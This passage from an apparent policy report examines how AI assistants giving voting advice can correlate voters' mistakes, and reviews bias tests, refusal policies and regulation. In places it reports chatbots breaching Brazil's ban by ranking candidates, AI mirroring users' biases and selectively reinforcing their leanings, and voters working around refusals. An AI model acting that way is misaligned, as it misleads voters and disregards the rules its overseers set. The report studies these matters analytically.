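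Adding more AI models to a vote helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. They estimated a correlation of about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. This is a correlation between the hidden tendencies behind the models' yes-or-no answers, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.56 in the table. In Li and Hai's simplest model, a correlation of 0.6 implies that the majority vote of an unlimited number of models, each right 80% of the time, would still be wrong about 14% of the time.

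Asking the same model again helped even less. Repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers gave almost no benefit. A voter who gets the same answer from an assistant three times has therefore learned little more than from asking once.

### When voters alone would be wrong

A shared adviser can also correct a majority. Suppose a misleading cost estimate has spread through the town, and each voter who judges alone picks the cheaper plan only 45% of the time. The jury theorem then implies that the majority in a large electorate of independent voters is almost surely wrong.

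Now 10% of voters copy an adviser who is right 80% of the time. When the adviser is right, the 100,000 followers and 405,000 of the other 900,000 voters choose the cheaper plan, which wins with 505,000 votes out of a million. The majority's accuracy rises from almost zero to 80%. The threshold is again about 9%, but here it is the share of voters who must copy the adviser for correct advice to change the result. Even an adviser who tossed a coin would raise the majority's accuracy to 50%.

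The drop from nearly 100% to 80% assumes that voters judging alone do better than chance on every question, so it does not fairly measure an assistant's effect across many elections. Suppose instead that *p* is 0.55 on some questions and 0.45 on the others. Large majorities without an adviser are then right only on the first kind, while those with an adviser above the threshold are right whenever the adviser is. An adviser who is right 80% of the time would therefore improve the majority's record if voters alone would have been right on 70% of questions, and worsen it if they would have been right on 90%.

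An assistant that relies on the same misleading estimate as the voters can't correct their error. For example, ISD found an outdated Pennsylvania mail-ballot rule in the models' answers. If voters already believe that rule, an assistant that repeats it may only confirm their belief.

It is hard to know which case applies, because few ballot questions have a correct answer that later becomes clear, and people disagree about whether elections have right answers at all. The adviser also matters less when voters' own accuracy is further from 50%. At a follow rate of 10%, the adviser can't change the majority's answer in a large electorate whose members, deciding on their own, are right 60% or 40% of the time.

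### Estimates instead of votes

Voters often have to judge an amount, such as how much a school bond will add to their property tax. For estimates like this, an exact formula relates the accuracy of a crowd to the accuracy of its members. If *xᵢ* is each person's estimate, *c* is the average estimate and *t* is the true amount, then:

(*c* − *t*)² = average of (*xᵢ* − *t*)² − average of (*xᵢ* − *c*)²

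In words, the crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates. To derive this, split each person's error into two parts, the distance from her estimate to the crowd's average and the distance from that average to the truth:

*xᵢ* − *t* = (*xᵢ* − *c*) + (*c* − *t*)

Squaring both sides and averaging over everyone gives the formula. The cross term, 2(*xᵢ* − *c*)(*c* − *t*), averages to zero because the differences between the estimates and the crowd's average add up to zero.

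Suppose the bond will really add $200 a year, and three voters guess $120, $180 and $330. Their average guess is $210, which is $10 too high. The average squared error of their guesses is 7,900, and their diversity, the average squared distance from $210, is 7,800. The difference is 100, the squared error of the average guess.

Now all three ask an assistant and accept its figure of $170. The average individual squared error drops from 7,900 to 900, so individual estimates are much better on this measure. But diversity falls to zero, and the crowd's error grows from $10 to $30. As with votes, a shared adviser can improve individual judgments while making the group less accurate.

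More varied estimates improve the average only if diversity increases more than the individual errors do. If the third voter had guessed $630 instead of $330, diversity would have increased, but the average would have been $310, much further from the truth. The crowd would also have done better to accept the assistant's figure if it had been $195.

Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without ‘Opinion Leaders’* (2017) describes an online experiment with more than 1,300 people. In some groups everyone had equal influence, while in others one opinion leader was in contact with everyone. Damon Centola, one of the researchers, said that discussion generally made people more accurate, but that opinion leaders were more likely to mislead a group than to improve it. These leaders kept their influence even on subjects they knew little about. An AI assistant could have the same effect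 if voters who trust it on national politics also trust it on a school bond, about which it may have much weaker information.

A shared error can affect the vote even though an election doesn't average people's estimates. Suppose each voter supports the bond if it will cost her less than her own limit. If the assistant tells everyone the cost is $170 when it is actually $200, voters with limits between those figures will vote yes, although they would vote no if they knew the true cost. Nobody will make the opposite mistake, whereas unrelated errors in voters' own estimates would at least partly cancel out.

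If 5% of voters have limits between $170 and $200, and they all believe the assistant, the yes vote will be five percentage points higher than if they knew the true cost. If only 3% of them ask the assistant and believe it, the difference will be 0.15 points.

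## Objections to the independence argument, and the replies

The argument that a shared assistant makes majorities less reliable assumes that voters would otherwise have judged more or less independently, that the harm from their shared mistakes outweighs the benefit of better advice, and that the election has a right answer. Critics can challenge each of these assumptions.

### Voters were never independent

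Parties, newspapers, friends and endorsements influenced voters long before chatbots existed. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe voter independence as "notoriously violated". The philosopher John Rawls similarly argued in 1971 that discussion influences voters' views, so simple probability calculations like Condorcet's do not apply (recounted in Estlund 1994, *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*). If real majorities were never almost certain to be right, chatbots can't have taken that certainty away.

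But a majority can be very reliable even when its members influence each other or share advisers. Suppose the town choosing between two school repair plans has three local sources of advice: a newspaper, a teachers' union and a taxpayers' group. Each is right 80% of the time, their mistakes are unrelated, and 6% of voters follow each one. The other 82% judge alone and are right 55% of the time, so they give the cheaper plan, which is the right choice, 45.1% of the total vote. Any one source's followers add another 6%, enough for a majority, so the plan loses only if all three sources are wrong. That happens 0.8% of the time, so in a large electorate the majority is right 99.2% of the time.

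An assistant's effect on this majority depends on where its followers got their advice before. The table assumes that the assistant is also right 80% of the time and that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the other sources.

| Advice before the assistant | What the assistant changes | Majority right before | Majority right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sources, each followed by 6% | It takes all their followers | 99.2% | 80% |
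| Three sources, each followed by 6% | It gains another 6%, who used to judge alone | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| One newspaper, followed by 18% | It takes half the newspaper's followers | 80% | 96% |

An assistant does most harm when it replaces several competing sources. The harm is much smaller when it reaches people whom the other sources missed, even if those people would otherwise have left the question blank. In a town where one newspaper dominates, an assistant can make the majority more likely to be right. But if the assistant finds the newspaper's article through a web search and repeats it, the majority will still be right only 80% of the time.

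Older influences on voters, such as parties, also often oppose each other. If two parties with the same number of followers recommend different plans, their followers' votes cancel out and the other voters decide the result. But if supporters of both parties follow the same wrong advice from one assistant, their votes no longer cancel out.

There is only limited evidence about which of these cases is most common. Several voters told NPR that they used chatbots for races with little news coverage, where an assistant may reach people who had no other adviser. But Rikki Powers used Claude to save many hours of research, so for him it partly replaced reading several sources. Researchers could survey assistant users about what they would have consulted instead.

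People also seem to make more varied mistakes than AI models do, even though they influence each other. Spiro cites earlier research in which the correlation between human forecasters' errors was typically 0.1 to 0.3, compared with an average of 0.77 for the three models in Spiro's own study. By the formula for the effective number of advisers, a crowd with a correlation of 0.2 is equivalent to at most five independent people, compared with 1.3 for the models. The human and model correlations come from different studies, so the comparison is rough.

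Estlund raises a different objection, which is that voters can follow the same opinion leader and still be independent in the sense that the jury theorem requires. In his example, a leader is right 80% of the time and does not vote, which also makes the leader a good stand-in for an AI assistant. Two voters choose between two options, with these probabilities:

| | Both voters right | Only one right | Both wrong |
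|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 26% | 48% | 6% |
| Leader wrong | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Each voter is right 60% of the time and agrees with the leader 60% of the time. Two voters are both right 36% of the time, which is 60% × 60%, so one being right doesn't make the other more likely to be right. Estlund compares this with a case where the same voters ignore the leader and are each right only 55% of the time. Deferring to the leader therefore makes them more accurate without making their mistakes correlated.

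But the example depends on a strange pattern of disagreement. The two voters always vote the same way when the leader is wrong, but agree only 40% of the time when the leader is right, although chance alone would produce 53%. The extra agreement in the first case cancels out the shortfall in the second. Two people could behave like this, but a large electorate could not, because with only two options, at least two of any three voters must agree. In a group of more than six voters, it is impossible for every pair to disagree 60% of the time, as Estlund's pair do when the leader is right.

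Estlund is right that a common influence doesn't prove that voters' mistakes are correlated. If everyone followed a leader who was never wrong, for example, there would be no mistakes to correlate. But when many voters follow a fallible assistant in much the same way, their mistakes will be correlated.

### Better advice may be worth the shared mistakes

An adviser that makes people's mistakes more alike may still be worth having if it prevents enough of them. He, Li and colleagues (*Tool and tutor?*, 2025) studied this trade-off at a large teaching hospital in China. After a lecture and a short workshop, 336 medical trainees each examined 30 chest scans and judged whether a growth in the lung was cancer. Different groups had help from an AI system during the workshop, while judging the scans, at both stages or at neither. The system marked the growth and estimated the probability of cancer,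 and it was correct on 25 of the 30 scans.

The researchers then calculated how every possible group of three trainees with the same kind of help would have decided by majority vote. They measured the loss from dependence as the difference between each group's accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if its members' mistakes had been unrelated.

| When trainees had AI help | One trainee right | Majority of three right | Majority right if mistakes were unrelated | Loss from dependence (points) |
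|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 |
| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 |
| While judging only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| At both stages | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |

AI help in the workshop made the trainees' mistakes slightly more alike, but their groups still became more accurate. These trainees judged the scans without AI, so they resemble voters who learn about politics from an assistant and later vote without asking it. Voters who fill in a ballot with a chatbot open are more like the trainees who had AI while judging. Those trainees' groups gained much more accuracy, and the loss from dependence fell by more than half.

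One reason is that the trainees without AI already made many of the same mistakes. When one of them misjudged a scan, an average of 47 of the other 83 misjudged it too. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 27. Among trainees who had AI only while judging, the figure was about 26, compared with the 20 expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. The AI seems to have corrected some of the shared mistakes that difficult scans caused.

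Trainees who had the system only while judging also rejected its answer more often when it was wrong (67% of scans) than when it was right (23%). The model of a shared adviser assumes that people copy good and bad advice equally often, so a large majority of followers can't be more accurate than the adviser. But groups of three trainees who had help at both stages were right 88.8% of the time, while the system was right on only 83.3% of the scans.

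In a second experiment, with 240 other trainees, some of the benefit lasted. One group had AI help for only the first 15 scans. They were right about 87.7% of the later scans, compared with 77.8% for trainees who never had help, and their loss from dependence was half as large.

Voting differs from this task in several ways. Doctors had established which growths were cancer by examining tissue after surgery or following the patient for three years. The system's developers had more than 40,000 confirmed diagnoses to train it on, but no one has a similar record of correct votes. The trainees could check the AI system's answer against the scan, while a voter who asks about an unfamiliar judge may have nothing to check the answer against. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people mostly couldn't tell which persuaders made more false claims. The trainees also knew that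 the system could be wrong, and the best performers won a prize.

A good shared adviser is more likely to help a group of three than a large electorate. He and colleagues could test a larger group with their existing data, by taking the majority view of all 84 trainees who had the same kind of help on each scan. With only 30 scans, though, the result would be imprecise.

Overall accuracy rose, but the mix of mistakes also changed. Among trainees who had AI help only while judging, the share of harmless growths they diagnosed as cancer fell from about 43% to 20%, but the share of cancers they missed rose from about 21% to 29%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to treat a healthy patient. Doctors may largely agree about that, but voters often disagree about which mistakes matter most.

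### When a vote has no correct answer

A renter who votes for rent control and a landlord who votes against it may both be right about what serves their interests. If elections only add up people's interests or values, no result is correct, so a majority can't find one. Estlund mentions this objection to the jury theorem but sets it aside. It is a strong objection to calling most election results simply right or wrong.

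Voters can still be wrong about which option serves their own values or interests, though. Suppose a measure would serve 60% of voters, in the sense that they would vote for it if they understood what it did. Every voter, on either side, recognises the option that serves them with probability *p*, which is 70%. The yes vote is then 60% × 70% + 40% × 30% = 54%. If *s* is the share of voters whom the measure would serve, the yes side's lead is:

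lead = (2*s* − 1)(2*p* − 1)

In this example the lead is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or eight points. As long as *p* is above one half and the same for both sides, the side that most people prefer wins in a large electorate of independent voters, though by a smaller margin than if nobody made mistakes.

Shared advice can change this even if it helps voters on average. Suppose the measure would benefit 60% of voters and harm the other 40%. An assistant correctly tells everyone who would be harmed to vote no, but it also tells a third of those who would benefit to vote no. Its followers vote in their own interest 80% of the time, compared with 70% on their own, yet only 40% of them vote yes. If 30% of voters follow the assistant, the yes vote falls to 49.8% and the measure fails. If the measure would benefit only 52% of voters, it would fail if about 5% of voters followed the assistant.

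In the German study, Gemini's advice likewise suited voters better on average than their actual votes did, but it recommended the AfD to many people who were better suited to other parties. The AfD would represent these people less well on issues where they are closer to another party, even if they were happy with the advice.

Representation can also change even when the advice contains no clear mistake. In the Japanese study, some models sent nearly all opponents of constitutional change to the Communist Party, although two other parties fitted them equally well on that issue. But a party elected for its view of the constitution also votes on taxes and defence, so if models break such ties in the same way, they could change parliament's policies on issues that the voters never mentioned.

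The independence argument applies less when an assistant changes what voters want. If the assistant persuades a voter to care more about schools and less about her tax bill, her new values would support a different vote, but neither vote would be a factual mistake. One might still object to a few companies having so much influence over voters' values, but that objection is about concentrated power and doesn't rely on the jury theorem.

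Researchers could separate the two cases by teaching voters the relevant facts after they have used an assistant, then asking whether they would still vote the same way. A voter who changes her mind after learning the bond's true cost probably made a mistake. If she keeps her choice, the assistant may have changed her priorities, or she may have wanted to vote that way all along. Comparing her with similar voters who had not used an assistant would help distinguish these two explanations.

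### Have crowds become less independent?

Most experiments on how crowds lose independence study people who influence each other, without AI. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich questions such as how long the border between Switzerland and Italy is. The students worked in groups of 12, answered each question five times and were paid for accuracy. For some questions they saw the group's average or everyone's answers after each round, and for others they saw only their own previous answer.

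When students saw other people's answers, their estimates became much less varied, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range of guesses. Someone who consulted such a group would find its members in close agreement, often on a wrong figure. The students also became more confident.

Some later accounts make this result sound worse than it was. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, 2012) and Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (*Enhanced or distorted wisdom of crowds?*, 2020) write that the group's error increased, but Lorenz and colleagues report no significant change, and if anything a slight decrease. By the formula relating a crowd's error to its diversity, if the group's error stays the same while diversity falls, the average individual error must also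 fall. So the students' individual estimates became more accurate on average, but the group's estimate improved little or not at all.

A larger experiment, published by Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017, found that influence can also help the group, depending on who influences whom. Becker (2018) gives the full results in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Some people worked alone. The others were in networks of 40 and could revise their estimates twice after seeing their connections' average estimate.

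In 13 networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, but the average person's error fell by 23% and the error of the group's average fell by 10%. People who started closer to the truth changed their estimates less, so they pulled the others towards them. People who worked alone improved much less, and their group averages did not improve significantly.

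Another 13 networks each had one randomly chosen person with many more connections than anyone else. The average estimates in these networks did not reliably improve. When the central person's estimate pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the group's average fell by 43%, and when it pulled the group away, the error rose by 19%. The central person's estimate could help even if it was less accurate than the group's average. For example, if the true number is 100 and the group's average is 90, an estimate of 120 still pulls the group in the right direction.

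An AI assistant with many users resembles the central person in these networks, although it usually has more information than a randomly chosen participant. The result is therefore relevant to numerical estimates, such as what a school bond will cost, but it is a weaker guide to the vote itself. Becker warns that influence may affect yes-or-no beliefs differently, because on such questions confident people tend to be more accurate only when the majority is already right. If the majority is wrong, discussion might strengthen its mistake.

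The shape of the network matters, but so does the distribution of people's first estimates. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues showed this by reanalysing four experiments on social influence with 2,885 people (*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, 2022). An assistant might therefore improve a crowd's judgment on one ballot measure and worsen it on another, even if the same people used it for both.

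Spiro looked for the influence of AI on a real crowd, the forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 1 with its first after February 1, 2023, and tested whether the crowd had moved towards the average forecast of three AI models.

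The crowd tended to move towards the models' forecasts, but it was also moving towards what eventually happened, as forecasters generally do when they learn more. After adjusting for this, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. When the models' forecast was ten percentage points above the crowd's, the crowd moved an estimated 0.2 points further towards it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 points away to 0.7 points towards.

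This is weak evidence that AI had no influence. If the estimated effect was real, the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting it. The study also covered only the first months of ChatGPT, but approximated AI advice with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the forecasters could not yet have used. It could therefore have missed forecasters copying the original ChatGPT when it disagreed with the later models. Those later models are now well out of date too.

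Metaculus forecasters also had good reason to ignore AI, because their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the three models'. On a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25, the crowd scored 0.084 and the best model 0.161. Metaculus combines forecasts by taking a median that gives more weight to recent ones, so a few people copying a chatbot might not have changed the result. Voters have much less reason to trust their own opinion when they ask about a judge they have never heard of.

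Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models made mistakes. Before ChatGPT, both overestimated the chance of technology events by about 25 percentage points, and their average errors across five subjects had a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned common human mistakes from their training data, in which case an assistant might repeat a voter's mistake back to her. After ChatGPT, the correlation fell to −0.28, the opposite of what you would expect if people were copying the models. But five subjects are too few to show much, and the change could easily be due to chance.

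None of these studies measured whether assistants make voters' mistakes more alike. Ash and colleagues' BallotBot experiment may already have suitable data. Researchers could check whether BallotBot users were more likely than guide users to get the same quiz questions wrong as each other.

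## What companies and regulators have done

Companies and regulators can change how many people get a recommendation and what it is, though they can't make voters fully independent of each other. If an assistant stops giving recommendations to half of the people who ask for one, the follow rate halves, and so does the assistant's effect on the margin. The correlation between voters' mistakes falls by about three-quarters, because it depends on the square of the follow rate. Making the advice more balanced reduces the tilt, but as many people may follow it as before, and they will still all make the same mistake when it is wrong.

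### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans political ads in ChatGPT and the use of OpenAI's products to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. These rules cover chatbots instructed to persuade, like those in the experiments described earlier, but not unintended political bias. For ordinary conversations, OpenAI promises to monitor its models for bias and keep ChatGPT's answers politically neutral. It has no explicit rule on whether ChatGPT may recommend a candidate to a voter who asks.

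Under Anthropic's more detailed standards, published in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. The company rewards such behaviour in training and repeats the instructions at the start of every conversation in its own app. It has trained its models to discuss political parties without taking sides, which fits Claude's initial refusal to tell Mia Taylor how to vote. But this doesn't settle whether Claude takes sides when it helps a self-described liberal vote strategically. Businesses that build their own products on Claude don't have to follow these standards.

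Google's election statement, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026), mainly describes tools in Google Search and Gemini for finding official information on polling places, registration deadlines and results. It doesn't mention bias tests or advice on whom to vote for. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found in June that Google's default search still didn't show AI answers about elections, but Gemini and the search engine's AI Mode did. Bernard also found no clear election policy at xAI, and cites a newspaper report that Grok will readily endorse candidates.

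OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all use the nonprofit Democracy Works for information about how to vote. An error in its data could reach users of all three companies' assistants. The risk is probably worth taking, since Democracy Works compiles the information with election officials, and different models were already giving some of the same wrong deadlines. Using the same source for voting information doesn't affect advice about which candidate to choose.

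Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) also reports that, when asked about the midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. These rates show that Claude usually looked for current information, but they don't measure whether it found the right page or read it correctly.

### How the bias tests work

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five versions of each. The versions range from an angrily worded liberal question to an angrily worded conservative one. On immigration, for example, the neutral version asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the angriest conservative version calls migration an invasion.

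Another OpenAI model then checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. It scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Angry liberal questions pulled the models away from neutrality more than angry conservative ones did.

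OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, but most of those answers presumably aren't about politics. If one answer in 1,000 were political, the estimate would allow up to 10% of political answers to be biased. The test also leaves out web search, which assistants often need for questions about recent or local candidates.

Anthropic tests models for even-handedness by giving them pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. A model scores badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's newer models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet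 4.6, scored 95% and 96% in April 2026.

The comparison between companies is only approximate because Claude, Grok and Llama had their usual standing instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini did not. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably affect the results. The test also covers mainly US politics, and it assesses only one answer at a time, so it would miss a lean that develops during a long conversation about a ballot.

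Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers, and Anthropic checked its scoring by having GPT-5 score a sample. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human scorers in a similar exercise. However, AI models can agree because they make the same mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues found on a similar task. The two models differed over evasive answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

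Neither test measures how concentrated a model's recommendations are. An assistant could argue equally well for all 15 Dutch parties, get a perfect score, and still recommend the same two parties to most people who asked it to choose. Each test examines one model at a time, so two assistants with perfect scores could also give every voter the same recommendation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in Anthropic's test, yet Gemini 3 Flash recommended the AfD to far more Germans than the expert model did. These are different versions of Gemini, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show why researchers need to test recommendations directly.

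Both companies count refusals as a fault, although OpenAI makes an exception for refusals that its rules justify. Bernard doubts that refusing to discuss politics is a sign of bias. Refusals can show bias if a model refuses one side more often than the other, but a model that refuses everyone does not favour any side. Penalising refusals also gives companies a reason to make their models answer more political questions.

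### Three ways to answer a voter

When a voter asks an AI chatbot how to vote, the chatbot can decline to answer, present the case for each option, or recommend the option that best fits the voter's stated values.

Joost van der Burgt, of the Dutch data protection authority, wants chatbots to refuse to give voting advice. He told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that chatbots already refuse requests such as those for help making improvised weapons, and should treat voting advice the same way. If chatbots always refused, nobody would have a recommendation to follow, so the tilt in their advice wouldn't matter.

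But voting advice is harder to separate from useful information than weapons advice is. Few people would object to a chatbot explaining which candidates support rent control. A voter who gets a refusal can ask about rent control, then taxes and schools, and soon have something close to a recommendation. The voters described earlier got past refusals in roughly this way.

People who know little about politics may find this harder. Chris Johnson knew that he was a libertarian and that ChatGPT could compare the candidates' voting records. Someone who has never heard of the candidates for judge may have no criterion to suggest. Refusals therefore withhold help mainly from the people who need it most. But those people are probably also the most likely to accept a recommendation without checking it, so refusing them may reduce the follow rate the most.

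Presenting each side would give voters some information and leave the choice to them. Jianlong Zhu, a computer science researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people should ask chatbots about parties but not for recommendations. In his research, people without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards, though they may not have learned more. The Stanford experiment with neutral instructions also found that voters tend to trust neutral answers more.

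An assistant can't present every side equally when there are a dozen candidates, or when it has much more information about one of them. According to NPR, ChatGPT told Adam Johnson that it had avoided assigning typical Democratic positions to Rachel Fetty Anderson without evidence. That was more accurate than guessing, but it left the comparison uneven. Balanced answers also don't help a voter who has read the arguments for and against a school bond and still can't decide.

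Recommendations based on a voter's stated values help the voter most. In the German study, Gemini's choices suited people better on average than their own votes did. But voters also follow these recommendations most often, so any bias in the matching has more effect. This approach can also mislead voters about the candidates. David Rand told The New York Times, in an article The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, that AI tends to mirror users' biases and describe candidates from the voter's point of view. Rafael Batista warned NPR that a chatbot may select information that reinforces a voter's existing leaning.

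An assistant could reduce these problems by showing how every candidate compares on the voter's priorities and naming all the candidates who fit about equally well. In Japan, it would have named all three parties that opposed changing the constitution, not just the Communists. Many voters would still follow the advice, but their votes would be less concentrated on one party.

### The Dutch warning and the EU's AI Act

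After its test in October 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urged but did not order companies to prevent people from using their chatbots for voting advice. The authority also argued that AI systems that give voting advice should have to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and consistency.

It is unclear whether ordinary chatbots count as high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says about it, for instance in instructions and advertising. The provider of a general-purpose assistant could therefore argue that the assistant is not meant to influence votes, even if many people ask it for voting advice. A company selling an AI voting adviser would find that argument harder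 to make, although it might say that its product only informs people.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, according to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien. But in November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses on this list.

The duties would not ban voting advice. They could reduce the tilt by making a system's matches more accurate, but some companies might stop giving voting advice rather than comply. Because each company would have to meet the duties separately, the duties wouldn't directly address several assistants giving the same advice.

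### Brazil's ban on recommendations

Brazil banned such advice before its October 2026 election. In March, its electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, unanimously approved *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which bars companies from offering AI systems that rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates or parties, even if the user asks. The systems also may not express political preferences or favour anyone, directly or indirectly. Companies must write compliance plans with deadlines and measurable indicators. Nunes Marques, the judge who presented the resolution, said it aimed to prevent algorithms from interfering in how people decide to vote.

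The rule is meant to reduce the follow rate to zero, whichever candidate an assistant favours, so it also bans recommendations based on a voter's own values.

Weeks later, the news agency AFP found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were still ranking candidates. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reports that ChatGPT listed Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema as the "technically" best options, although Freitas had ruled out running for president. Flávio Bolsonaro, the main rival of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in the polls, came last on the chatbots' lists or did not appear. The rule sets no specific penalties. A lawyer told AFP that the court could impose daily fines, but companies could challenge the amounts.

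ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, tested seven assistants before and after the ban. Its *Boca de IA* (2026) gives the share of each assistant's answers that ranked or prioritised candidates.

| Assistant | March 2026, before the ban | May 2026, after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
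| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |

The average rose from 66% to 78%, but Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. In March it blocked election questions, and in April Meta switched it to a new model. Without Meta AI, the average fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. Each assistant answered only about a dozen questions, so a single answer could change its score by eight or nine percentage points. The results show that most assistants did not comply with the ban, but they don't show that the ban made them worse.

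ITS Rio also counted rankings by any criterion, because no court had yet settled what the rule covered. When asked in May who the best presidential candidate was, Claude, Perplexity and ChatGPT all declined to name one. Each then described the race, starting with Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, the two leaders in the polls. Few of the seven assistants mentioned the candidates with the least support. Such answers can help the front-runners without recommending anyone, and several assistants may help them in the same way.

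The second test took place more than four months before the election, so the assistants may have changed by election day. Brazil's federal prosecution service (MPF, 2026) published an agreement under which prosecutors were to review the institute's reports and contact companies whose assistants broke the rules.

### US policy and the risk of government influence

No US federal rule seems to deal specifically with what chatbots may tell voters about candidates. A July 2025 executive order aims to keep "woke" AI out of government use, though Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) notes that it was unclear how companies could comply. The order covers only the AI that federal agencies buy, but it could still affect the answers voters get, because a company might well use the same model for agencies and the public.

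The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, has proposed a broader policy under which it might treat a company as deceiving consumers if the company distorts its AI system's answers for ideological reasons without telling users. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, points out that the proposed policy statement is not a rule and creates no new legal duties by itself. The statement indicates how the agency would apply existing deception law, including how clearly a company would have to disclose what it was doing.

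Such a disclosure might make users more cautious and so reduce the follow rate. But the proposal concerns deliberate distortion, and most of the leans described in this report have no known ideological motive. It would probably not affect an assistant that recommends too few small parties because it knows little about them.

According to CyberScoop, opponents from across the political spectrum say that the FTC is exceeding its legal authority and infringing free speech. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The objection is especially serious in an election, because the officials who decide what counts as neutral may belong to a party on the ballot.

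An opinion article in The New Republic (2026) gives an example of such pressure. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general sent formal demands to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such unflattering answers might be consumer fraud. Even if a court rejected this theory, a company might change its chatbot's answers to avoid a dispute.

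It is hard to tell how far companies have already responded to political pressure. Anthropic published its results on even-handedness while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). But Anthropic had been reporting tests of political bias since February 2025, months before the administration's executive order, so the pressure can't be the only reason for the tests.

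Government pressure could also make assistants more alike. At present, their different political leanings partly cancel out. If every company adjusted its models to the same official definition of neutrality, and that definition favoured the governing party, all the assistants would lean towards that party. Voters who compared several assistants would then be less likely to notice the bias.

But without regulation, the companies' owners can still influence their chatbots' answers. The New Republic describes four changes, identified by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that brought Grok into line with Elon Musk's beliefs. One was an instruction not to name Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation.

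A rule gives the government more power when officials have to make political judgments to enforce it. Under Brazil's ban on recommendations, the court mainly has to check whether a chatbot recommended a candidate. The ban on indirect favouritism requires more political judgment, such as whether listing Lula first favours him or reflects the polls. The same court barred former president Jair Bolsonaro from running for office, so supporters of his son Flávio might not trust it to decide. A law that only required companies to publish how often their assistants recommend each party would carry less of this risk, because officials would not have to decide which answers were fair.

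## Better sources and more varied advice

An assistant can follow every rule on neutrality and still pass on a wrong fact, and several assistants can pass on the same one. Better sources would make such mistakes rarer, and more varied advice would make it less likely that the same mistake reaches many voters.

### Public records of candidates' positions

Election bodies could publish what each party or candidate stands for in a form that software can read. Hall (2026), in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, suggests a standard interface that every AI system could query on equal terms. The idea follows voting advice applications, which already combine parties' own answers to standard questions with experts' judgments. One such application, Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, drew over 21 million users in 2021.

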